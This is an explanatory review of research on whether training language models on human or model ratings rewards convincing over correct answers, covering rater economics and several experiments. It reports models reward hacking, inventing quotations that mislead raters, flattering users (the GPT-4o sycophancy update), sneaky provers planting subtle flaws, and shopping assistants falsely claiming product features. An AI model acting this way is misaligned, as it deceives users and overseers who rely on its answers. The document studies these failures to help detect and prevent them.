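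"Unambiguously" is a strict standard, and a model might do a little better than chance from an opening page and the wording of the options. Correctness rose in the control, which suggests the model had some room to improve, if the researchers shortened the stories the same way there. Still, a model that usually can't determine the answer has to guess and then defend its guess.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. A reward model that can't check an argument against the story will score right and wrong answers about equally, so h and f in the approval formula are nearly the same. The trained model therefore received almost no reward for choosing the right option, and could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

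The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense style that made errors hard to find. It is less clear how the limit would help a wrong program pass a rater's tests, and the reward for passing easy tests is enough to explain that result.

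Wen and his co-authors replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long source for every answer, and that a reward model that never sees the story simulates that weakness. They also pointed to an earlier experiment in which human judges had not seen the whole story. They defended shortening the stories by saying that developers without large computing budgets face the same limitation, and noted that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

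The reply is partly persuasive about the reward model. Many raters don't open the source, so their ratings contain little information about whether an answer is faithful to it. But the raters in this experiment could search the story for three minutes, and they rejected more than half of the starting model's wrong answers. A reward model that never sees the story is a much weaker judge than they were. The judges in the earlier experiment also had other help, such as marks showing which quotations were genuine. And a rater's lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the model answering the question.

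Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper describes its training as standard RLHF and doesn't mention these restrictions. The paper's claim to novelty depends on that description. Wen and colleagues said their misleading models had arisen from ordinary practice, whereas earlier researchers had produced such models on purpose, with special prompts, data or rewards.

### The repaired experiment

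The critics then trained a reading model again with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

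To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain.

However, the same test weakens another of Chandna and colleagues' conclusions, that missing information entirely explains the original model's reward hacking (its reward rose while its accuracy fell). When the information was missing again, reward hacking did not return. Something else must have contributed to it, either the older model or the original instructions, and they did not test these separately. The original effect may therefore be hard to reproduce for reasons that have little to do with the shortened stories.

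This definition of reward hacking also excludes a model whose accuracy stays near chance while its arguments grow more convincing, even though such a model would mislead more people. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only about two points, and the result would have been nearly as worrying if accuracy had not changed.

Nobody can tell whether training made the model better at misleading raters in the repaired experiment, because the critics had no human raters. In terms of the approval formula, they measured q but not f. Their argument that a model probably has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people is sensible, but it doesn't replace a measurement.

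Both accuracy (q) and the share of wrong answers that raters accept (f) could have risen. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72% and f rises from 40% to 65%. Out of every 100 answers, raters would accept about 20 wrong ones before training and 18 afterwards, because there would be fewer wrong answers even though each would be much more likely to be accepted. A developer would probably be happy with this trade, but a user who received one of the wrong answers would be worse off.

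The critics also repaired only one of the three setups. They argue that the task-specific reward has the same fault, because its reward model was trained and run without the story, but they did not retrain a model with that reward. For programming, they examined the code and ran some small checks. Each of their reading runs took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their budget did not cover more runs.

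### What the dispute leaves standing

These raters accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting ones on the same questions, and they put in at least as much effort where the researchers could measure it. The critique does not affect this finding, which holds regardless of how the models came to write those answers.

The reading model learned to satisfy a reward model that had no access to the story. Its answers also persuaded human raters, who could see the story but often missed invented quotations. So a developer can't assume that people will notice when a model has learned to exploit a weak automatic judge.

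The evidence does not support the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large. In the reading task, the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the information to judge whether an answer was correct. Both conditions push training towards persuasion, so the 24-point rise is best read as the result of training under them. It could overstate the effect in a pipeline where both models can see the source, and Chandna and colleagues think it probably does, by a wide margin.

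The programming result is better supported, but it is not strictly about RLHF because the training used no human ratings. Instead, the reward was designed to imitate raters' habit of running a few easy tests. Developers who can test programs automatically can address this problem by using more and harder tests. The result is more relevant to work that cannot be tested so thoroughly, where raters may be able to do only a few simple checks.

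Neither side disputes that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates one, and that deployed systems that learned from their users' reactions have misled people. Other training experiments are consistent with this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language rose together. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding a model only for changing a listener's beliefs raised its fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six.

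Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the rating experiment with human raters since the critique appeared. A repeat would need a model and a reward model that can both see the whole source, and raters who judge answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. The researchers would have to report how often raters accept right answers as well as wrong ones. They could also vary how much of the source the reward model sees. Developers' own rewards probably fall between those in the two experiments, because some of the ratings behind them come from people who checked the answer and some from people who only read it.

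## Is there other evidence that training on ratings rewards convincing answers?

There is other evidence, but it is less direct than the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. Much of it comes from model judges, some is mathematical, and one case comes from a company's account of its own product. Three of the studies below used human judges, but none of those three trained a model on human ratings and then tested whether it had become more misleading.

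### Do explanations help readers spot errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the term error verifiability for how well a model's explanation helps a reader tell whether its answer is right. To measure it, they ask for two verdicts, one on the bare answer and one on the answer with its explanation. They then sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the verdict on the bare answer was right. Their balanced score is the share of correct verdicts given with the explanation in view, averaged over the four groups:

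v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

Each group counts equally, however few answers it contains. A judge who accepts everything scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, and so averages 0.5, the same as guessing, even if the model is right nine times in ten.

The table shows how Tulu 3.1, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, scored on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate example answers. In the next stage, direct preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without building a separate reward model.

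| Group | Answer | Verdict on the bare answer | Score after fine-tuning | Score after preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| True positive (TP) | Right | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Balanced score | | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

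The groups are named for the verdict on the bare answer. The 0.717 is the share of these wrong answers that the judges caught after reading the explanation, not a false positive rate, so a higher figure is better.

The judges behind these figures were all models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Preference optimisation raised the share of questions that Tulu answered correctly from 66% to 82%, but the judges caught fewer of the wrong answers that remained. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the explanations more fluent and so removed cues that would have helped the judges spot the wrong ones.

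The paper reports the same scores for another model, OLMo 2, and for three more benchmarks. Between the two stages, 14 of the 16 scores for groups of wrong answers fell, and 14 of the 16 for groups of right answers rose. The new explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but do not seem to have made them generally worse at telling the two apart. For both models, the balanced score fell on GSM8K but rose on the other three benchmarks.

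The fall in the false-positive group on GSM8K is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. The paper's tables give three different values of this score for the finished version of Tulu on the same benchmark (0.656, 0.506 and 0.424), and these differ by more than the fall itself, which was from 0.717 to 0.602. The wrong answers at the two stages also came from different questions. A model that has learned to solve the easier problems makes its remaining mistakes on harder ones, where judges would probably miss more errors however the model wrote. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same questions. Some of the preferences may also have come from models instead of people.

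Stronger models usually scored lower. On GSM8K, three models with seven or eight billion parameters had balanced scores between 0.76 and 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 scored between 0.57 and 0.65. After reading DeepSeek-V3's explanations, the judges still rejected only 26% of the wrong answers they had rejected when they saw the answer alone.

The set-up may exaggerate this. The judges could reason briefly before giving a verdict on a bare answer, but had to reply yes or no at once when they saw the explanation. DeepSeek-V3 also got only about 4% of the questions wrong, so the figure is based on few cases, and some of those could be mistakes in the gold labels. Zhu and colleagues describe the trend as consistent across five benchmarks, but there are exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick answered 90% correctly and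 had the highest balanced score.

Another part of the study comes closer to isolating style. Zhu and colleagues had Tulu rewrite three models' explanations in a professional style, as numbered steps, or in simpler words, and told it to keep the reasoning and final answer the same. On GSM8K, all nine combinations of model and style made the judges worse at catching errors in the false-positive group, by six to 19 points. On MATH500, some combinations made the judges worse and others made them better. Tulu may also have smoothed over some mistakes as it rewrote, so the rewrites may have changed more than style.

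New information helped on the mathematics. In one method, the rewriting model compared an explanation with other attempts at the same question and marked the places where they disagreed. On GSM8K, this raised Tulu's score in the false-positive group from 0.424 to 0.606. The method did not work reliably on factual questions, where the judges improved consistently only after a stronger model checked each claim and noted the errors in the text.

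The only people in the study were 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to 40 MATH500 problems without calculators or scratch paper. Each saw eight bare answers and eight with explanations. They judged 83.6% of the bare answers correctly and 80.9% of the explained ones. The difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150, and the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the explanations may have had no effect. The students had passed a test of spotting errors, which makes them better judges than most people, yet reading the worked reasoning did not measurably help them.

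The researchers used the students mainly to check whether models could replace human judges. Cohen's kappa between the students and the models was about 0.5 in the settings the researchers chose. If both accept half the answers, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on three in four. That is enough agreement to make the model judges informative, but not enough to treat their scores as human error rates.

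### Agreement with the user

An answer can convince people by telling them what they already think. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it endorses a user's belief even when the belief is false. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found signs of a cause in the preference data used in training. With truthfulness and other qualities held constant, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this finding to work out when training makes the bias larger.

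They consider questions in which the user has revealed a false belief. Some of the answers a model might give endorse the belief and others correct it. RLHF usually holds the model close to its starting point, and a number β describes how hard the reward pushes it away. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. It follows that

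odds of endorsing after training = odds before × (m_endorse / m_correct),

where each m is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers of that kind. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on a question exactly when m_endorse is larger than m_correct. If training pushes only gently, this comes down to whether endorsing answers have the higher average reward.

The reward comes from raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward for endorsing answers minus the average reward for correcting answers equals the average of ln[P / (1 − P)] over all pairs of one endorsing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that raters prefer the endorsing one. Gentle training increases sycophancy when this average is above zero.

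A mild bias can have a large effect when β is high. Suppose that raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, and that the starting model endorses the false belief in 30% of its answers. With the same rater preference, training raises that share to 39% if β is 1 and to 76% if β is 5. If the starting model is so confident of the facts that it never endorses the belief, the share stays at zero.

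Raters can also favour endorsement in most pairs without making the model more sycophantic, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many weak preferences the other way. For example, if raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent, the average of ln[P / (1 − P)] is about −0.09, so gentle training reduces sycophancy slightly.

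These results are theorems that assume unlimited ratings, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and perfect optimisation. To see whether the condition occurs in practice, Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions. They added a false belief to each question, with a line such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and generated 64 endorsing answers and 64 corrections. The reward models gave endorsing answers the higher average score for 30% to 40% of the questions, but for most questions they scored the corrections higher.

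The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where endorsement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others. This supports the account of how optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, but the test involved no new human raters, so the link to people's preferences still rests on the theory and earlier data.

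Agreement bias can arise without deference to a machine. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder, or she may share the user's misconception and think the correction is wrong. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training should produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because separate raters are less likely to hold the same false belief. Nobody seems to have tested this.

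They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on answers that endorse a false belief. To apply it, the developer would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer endorses one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers to their own questions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

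OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Its tentative explanation was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither post reported an experiment that removed only the thumbs data from the update, so we can't tell how much of the problem that data caused.

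The episode is weak evidence about paid raters. They usually judge answers to other people's questions under written instructions, and a developer can test them against gold labels. Users rate answers only when they choose to, in conversations about their own lives, and a thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct, that it was kind or that it settled an argument. The main reward signal, which OpenAI credited with restraining sycophancy, may have drawn on paid raters' labels, but in its post OpenAI says only that its reward signals come from a variety of sources.

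Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it at that stage. The company released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It had used users' approval both to train the model and to test the result, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on the test.

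OpenAI said afterwards it would add evaluations for sycophancy and treat behavior problems in a model as grounds for blocking its release, even when tests with users looked good.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Training can make a model's answers harder to check even when it doesn't reward human approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only when a program found its final answer correct. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later in training its working became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those it wrote at the start of training.

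Replacing human ratings with automatic checks therefore doesn't guarantee answers that people can verify, and if people judge a model's answers less accurately after training, the cause may be something other than raters' preference for polished answers.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model whose solutions were both right and easy to check. They used two models:

- The verifier is a small model that reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiment, it had a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training that the other model had.
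- The prover is a larger model that writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

Training goes in rounds. Each round starts with a new verifier, which learns from a mixture of solutions that includes the tricks of earlier provers. The prover then trains against that verifier. In terms of the approval formula, the aim is to keep h (the share of right answers accepted) high and f (the share of wrong answers accepted) low, even when a model is trained to raise f. Ordinary RLHF usually has no such adversary to expose the judge's weak points.

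The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end they judged its solutions as well as they judged the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. Since people did the judging, this is the best evidence here that training can raise accuracy without making errors harder for people to find. The model trained only on correctness still solved more problems than the helpful prover, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

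The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for the contractors to spot, and its solutions from late in training often had a single subtle flaw, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. This part of the human evidence comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If it holds up, solutions written to deceive a small model also deceive hurried people, as Wen and colleagues found with a reward model that was not given the story.

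In one test, the researchers trained a prover only to convince the verifier, and counted the attack as a success once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Attacks on the smallest verifiers tested kept succeeding until the fourth round. Against verifiers ten times as large, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. With model judges, then, rewarding a model for being convincing can ruin its accuracy if the judge is weak enough, and training the judge on deceptive answers makes it harder to exploit.

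The method needs a gold label for every training problem, and the experiments covered only arithmetic that most adults could do with more time. It also worked badly when the verifier was as large as the prover or much smaller than a thousandth of its size, though different settings might have helped.

### Ratings after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether the timing of feedback changes what a model learns. They trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A customer who asks which television has 8K resolution, for example, will probably be pleased to hear that the cheapest one does, but less pleased to find out later that it doesn't. The evaluator rated the conversation either as soon as it ended (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement (hindsight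 feedback).

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Once the evaluator has seen the outcome, exaggeration no longer improves the rating. This works even if a model simulates the outcome, as long as the simulation doesn't rely on the assistant's claims.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer and gave all the training feedback, so neither assistant was trained on human ratings. As training on immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. The assistant learned to say that products had features they lacked.

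Liang and colleagues then tested two finished assistants on 200 people recruited online, 100 per assistant. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
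|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 if the person bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

The first ratings of the two assistants were almost the same, although one had led people to make much worse decisions. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. People's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the quality of their decisions for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other one.

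These participants accepted false claims because they had no way to check them, rather than because they ignored available evidence. The result is therefore closest to rating work in which the source is unavailable. The test also compared the two assistants only with each other, so the claim that immediate feedback made the assistant worse than it was before training relies on the results from simulated customers.

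Hindsight feedback still consists of ratings, which suggests that the problem in this experiment was asking for them before the evaluator had the relevant facts. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same idea. But the evaluator learned only about the product the customer bought. In one example, an assistant trained on hindsight feedback accurately described the most expensive of three dishwashers but didn't mention that a cheaper one also met the customer's requirement. The customer bought the expensive one, and because it met the requirement, the evaluator had no reason to object.

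## Is accepting without checking a sensible response to cost and pay?

A rater who accepts an answer without checking it may be using her time sensibly. Checking takes effort, most answers from a good model are right, and a wrong one usually harms someone other than the rater. This explains some over-acceptance, but not the errors that raters miss after checking carefully.

### When a check pays

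Suppose a rater will accept an answer unless a check turns up a mistake. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the rater's own loss from passing an error, and c the cost of checking. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is (1 − p)·L. If she does, she pays c and still passes the errors that the check misses, so her expected loss is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)·L. She gains from checking only if

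(1 − p)·d·L > c.

For a rater whose time is worth $15 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $2.50. If 90% of the answers are right and a check finds half of the errors, she finds one error in every 20 checks. Those 20 checks cost $50, so checking is worthwhile only if accepting an error would cost her more than $50. If 98% of the answers are right, that threshold rises to $250.

| Share of answers that are right | Checks per error found | Loss at which checking starts to pay | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
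|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | $10 | 500 |
| 90% | 20 | $50 | 100 |
| 98% | 100 | $250 | 20 |
| 99.5% | 400 | $1,000 | 5 |

Checking is therefore less worthwhile when the model is better. The table may understate this effect, because it assumes that a check finds half of the errors however good the model is. If a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot and a check finds only a quarter of them, the figure at 98% rises to $500.

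Raters can check less and still pass fewer errors if the model is more accurate. A rater who checks nothing from a model that is 98% accurate passes 20 wrong answers per 1,000, while one who checks everything from a 90% accurate model and catches half the errors passes 50. But if raters accept every answer, their ratings can't be used to train the model to correct its remaining mistakes.

A missed error can also hurt the developer far more than the rater. A wrong drug dose in a training example might cost the developer thousands of dollars to fix but cost the rater who passed it nothing. It is then sensible for her to skip the check, even though that is bad for the developer.

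Checking is even less worthwhile if it sometimes leads the rater to reject a right answer. If this happens with 5% of right answers, and each wrong rejection costs her $20, the threshold in the 90% case rises from $50 to $68. Her decision to check also depends on how accurate she thinks the model is. If she thinks 98% of its answers are right when only 90% are, she will skip checks that would have been worthwhile.

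### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" to mean settling for an option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to people answering questionnaires. He argued that they take more shortcuts when the questions are hard, when they are less able to answer, and when they have little motivation. Raters are in a similar position because they answer one question after another for a fee, and usually nobody sees how they reached their answers.

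A satisficing rater needs only a standard for what is good enough, not estimates of the quantities in the inequality. A fluent answer may meet that standard on a first reading. Under the inequality, by contrast, fluency reduces checking only if it raises the rater's estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

Moray and Inagaki ask how much monitoring a situation warrants, and that question applies to paid raters too. If a job pays for three minutes of work and a proper check takes ten, a missed error may be due more to the job's terms than to the rater's attitude.

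It is hard to say how much checking is warranted, even in a simulator. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the lowest-cost way to divide attention in a simulated flight and compares it with how people behaved in earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first but became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent. In that model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. The inequality above instead implies fewer checks for a more reliable machine, because it includes different costs.

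### Pay and time limits

The $15 an hour in the example is the median wage that 160 US data workers reported in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey also found that 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier with their work than most, and not all of them rate model outputs.

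In September 2025, the Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the outputs of Google's AI products. General raters started at $16 an hour and more specialised ones at $21, according to their accounts, which are reprinted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025). One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another said a supervisor had told her to get her numbers up and not worry about what she was putting out. Google replied that the ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models. If so, errors in these ratings would distort Google's evaluations more than its training.

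Workers who rated Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, already faced short time limits, sometimes as little as three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Specialists can earn far more. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and work for licensed professionals pays $75 to $200, according to figures from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports an advertised rate of $400 for a civil rights attorney. Pay also varies by location. The platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).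 These are mostly advertised rates, and workers may receive less.

Higher pay makes each minute of checking more expensive, but an expert may need fewer minutes. Suppose a doctor paid $180 an hour checks each medical answer in two minutes and finds 90% of the errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, each error she finds costs about $67, compared with $50 for the $15-an-hour rater who takes ten minutes and finds half. The developer pays about a third more per error found, but the doctor misses 10% of the errors instead of 50%.

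Whether a rater or her employer pays for extra checking depends on how the rater is paid. If she earns an hourly wage and has no target to meet, ten more minutes of checking takes effort but doesn't lower her pay, and her employer pays the $2.50. If she earns a fixed fee per task, the extra time lowers her hourly earnings. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were paid 60 pence per pair of answers, which worked out to over £13 an hour. If they had spent ten minutes on each pair, they would have earned £3.60 an hour.

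Checking can cost the rater even more under a strict time limit. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. Suppose a task pays $3.75 for 15 minutes, and a careful check would take ten minutes more. A rater who checked would lose the $3.75 and $2.50 worth of time, a total of $6.25. With the 90% model, checking would then be worthwhile only if passing an error cost her more than $125.

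But time has this value only if the rater has something else to do with it. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A rater with an empty queue and no time limit could check an answer without losing income, so if she still didn't check, lost pay would not be the reason.

### Audits

Most raters don't suffer directly from the errors they accept, so L depends largely on whether anyone catches those errors. L is roughly the chance that someone reviews the rating, times the chance that the reviewer notices the error, times the penalty.

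If a developer reviews 5% of ratings and always spots the error, the penalty has to exceed $1,000 for the rater's expected loss to exceed $50. That is about 67 hours' pay at $15 an hour. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $5,000. No developer could fine a rater that much for one mistake, though losing the job might cost her as much.

Raters fear losing their jobs. Bianet reports that workers on one project openly worried that a single poorly rated task would get them removed. According to Infobae, Outlier's terms let it suspend pay during an investigation and close an account without notice for any reason. Dagens PS mentions a worker who said a platform had closed their account over cheating accusations, which the worker denied, and left $3,000 unpaid.

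A severe penalty doesn't encourage checking unless it falls mainly on raters who let errors through. A rater who expects to lose her account eventually, however well she works, gains nothing by checking more. She may do better to finish as many tasks as possible while the work lasts.

Comparing raters with one another can further discourage checking. At GlobalLogic, a second rater assessed the same case, and the two met if they disagreed. One worker told the Guardian that the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answer. Even without bullying, a rater who catches a convincing error may find that the other rater disagrees. If the second rater missed factual errors as often as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, a rater who correctly rejected a wrong answer would face disagreement about four times in five, while one who accepted it would usually face none.

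When raters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, they therefore benefit from checking only for errors that other raters also catch. To reward them for finding subtler errors, a developer needs gold labels from people with more time or knowledge.

### Raters who use language models

A rater can also check more cheaply by asking a language model. Suppose this takes 30 seconds, worth 12.5 cents at $15 an hour, and finds 30% of the errors. With the 90% model, asking is worthwhile whenever passing an error would cost more than $4.17. A ten-minute check finds more errors but is worthwhile only when passing one would cost more than $50.

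Crowdworkers had a strong incentive to use ChatGPT secretly, because they could have kept most of the fee and submitted more accurate labels. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles for less than $0.003 each, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. Its labels were also about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers' on average.

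In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They used keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summaries are easy to hand to a model, and the researchers warned that the estimate might not apply to other work. The estimate is also old, and In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* discusses the end of Mechanical Turk.

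The practice has continued among better-paid raters. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI they are meant to assess. A spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them doing so, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, though this doesn't show how common it is.

When a rater copies a model's verdict, the developer is paying a human for a model's judgment. The developer may then compare these ratings with a model judge's verdicts and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. But a model can also help a rater find evidence, so the risk depends on whether she reads that evidence or only copies the model's conclusion.

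### Testing the account with mazes

If raters skip checks because checking takes effort, they should accept fewer errors when checking becomes easier or accuracy pays more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested both predictions in five experiments with 731 people in total. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the effort of relying on the machine, perhaps without realizing it.

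Participants saw a maze and chose which of its four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Some participants also saw an explanation, either a highlighted path through the maze or a written list of moves such as "left, left, up". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

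People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path reduced these mistakes in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work, but made no clear difference in the easy mazes or in the medium ones, where the researchers had also predicted an effect. The written moves did not reduce mistakes at any difficulty, presumably because following them through the maze took about as much effort as solving it.

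In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. The group is small, but the result suggests that people don't follow a machine when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

In the test of pay, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents, as the inequality predicts. If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five and a check always finds the mistake, checking adds 10 cents to the expected bonus at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The experiments paid about $12 an hour, so 10 cents is worth about 30 seconds of a participant's time, and 0.2 cents is worth less than one second.

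At least in this task, highlighting the path, which made checking easier, had a larger effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold. The paper reports model coefficients of 2.47 for the highlighted path and 0.93 for the larger bonus. If these are log-odds, as they appear to be, the highlighted path would cut a 50% rate of accepting wrong exits to about 8%, and the larger bonus would cut it to about 28%.

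A weakness of the account is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, since one can always say that an unhelpful explanation didn't save enough effort. In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to measure that saving separately. They let 76 people choose between working without an explanation for 100 credits and working with one for less, and adjusted the lower offer until the two options were roughly equally attractive. People gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents) for a highlighted path than for written moves. They also gave up more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones. People therefore valued explanations more where, according to the account, explanations save more effort, although the highlighted path had not clearly reduced mistakes in the medium mazes.

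A maze is much easier to check than most model outputs. Anyone can see when a line crosses a wall, and participants had learned from practice rounds with feedback how often the AI was wrong. Someone checking a legal argument may read every step and still not know which one is false. The experiments show that the effort of checking and the rewards offered affect over-acceptance when people can find the error, but not how often raters can find it.

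### Testing the account with paid fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered a bonus for a task much closer to ordinary rating. Online raters used web searches to decide whether single sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. They were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI fact-checker. Raters in the bonus groups received an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

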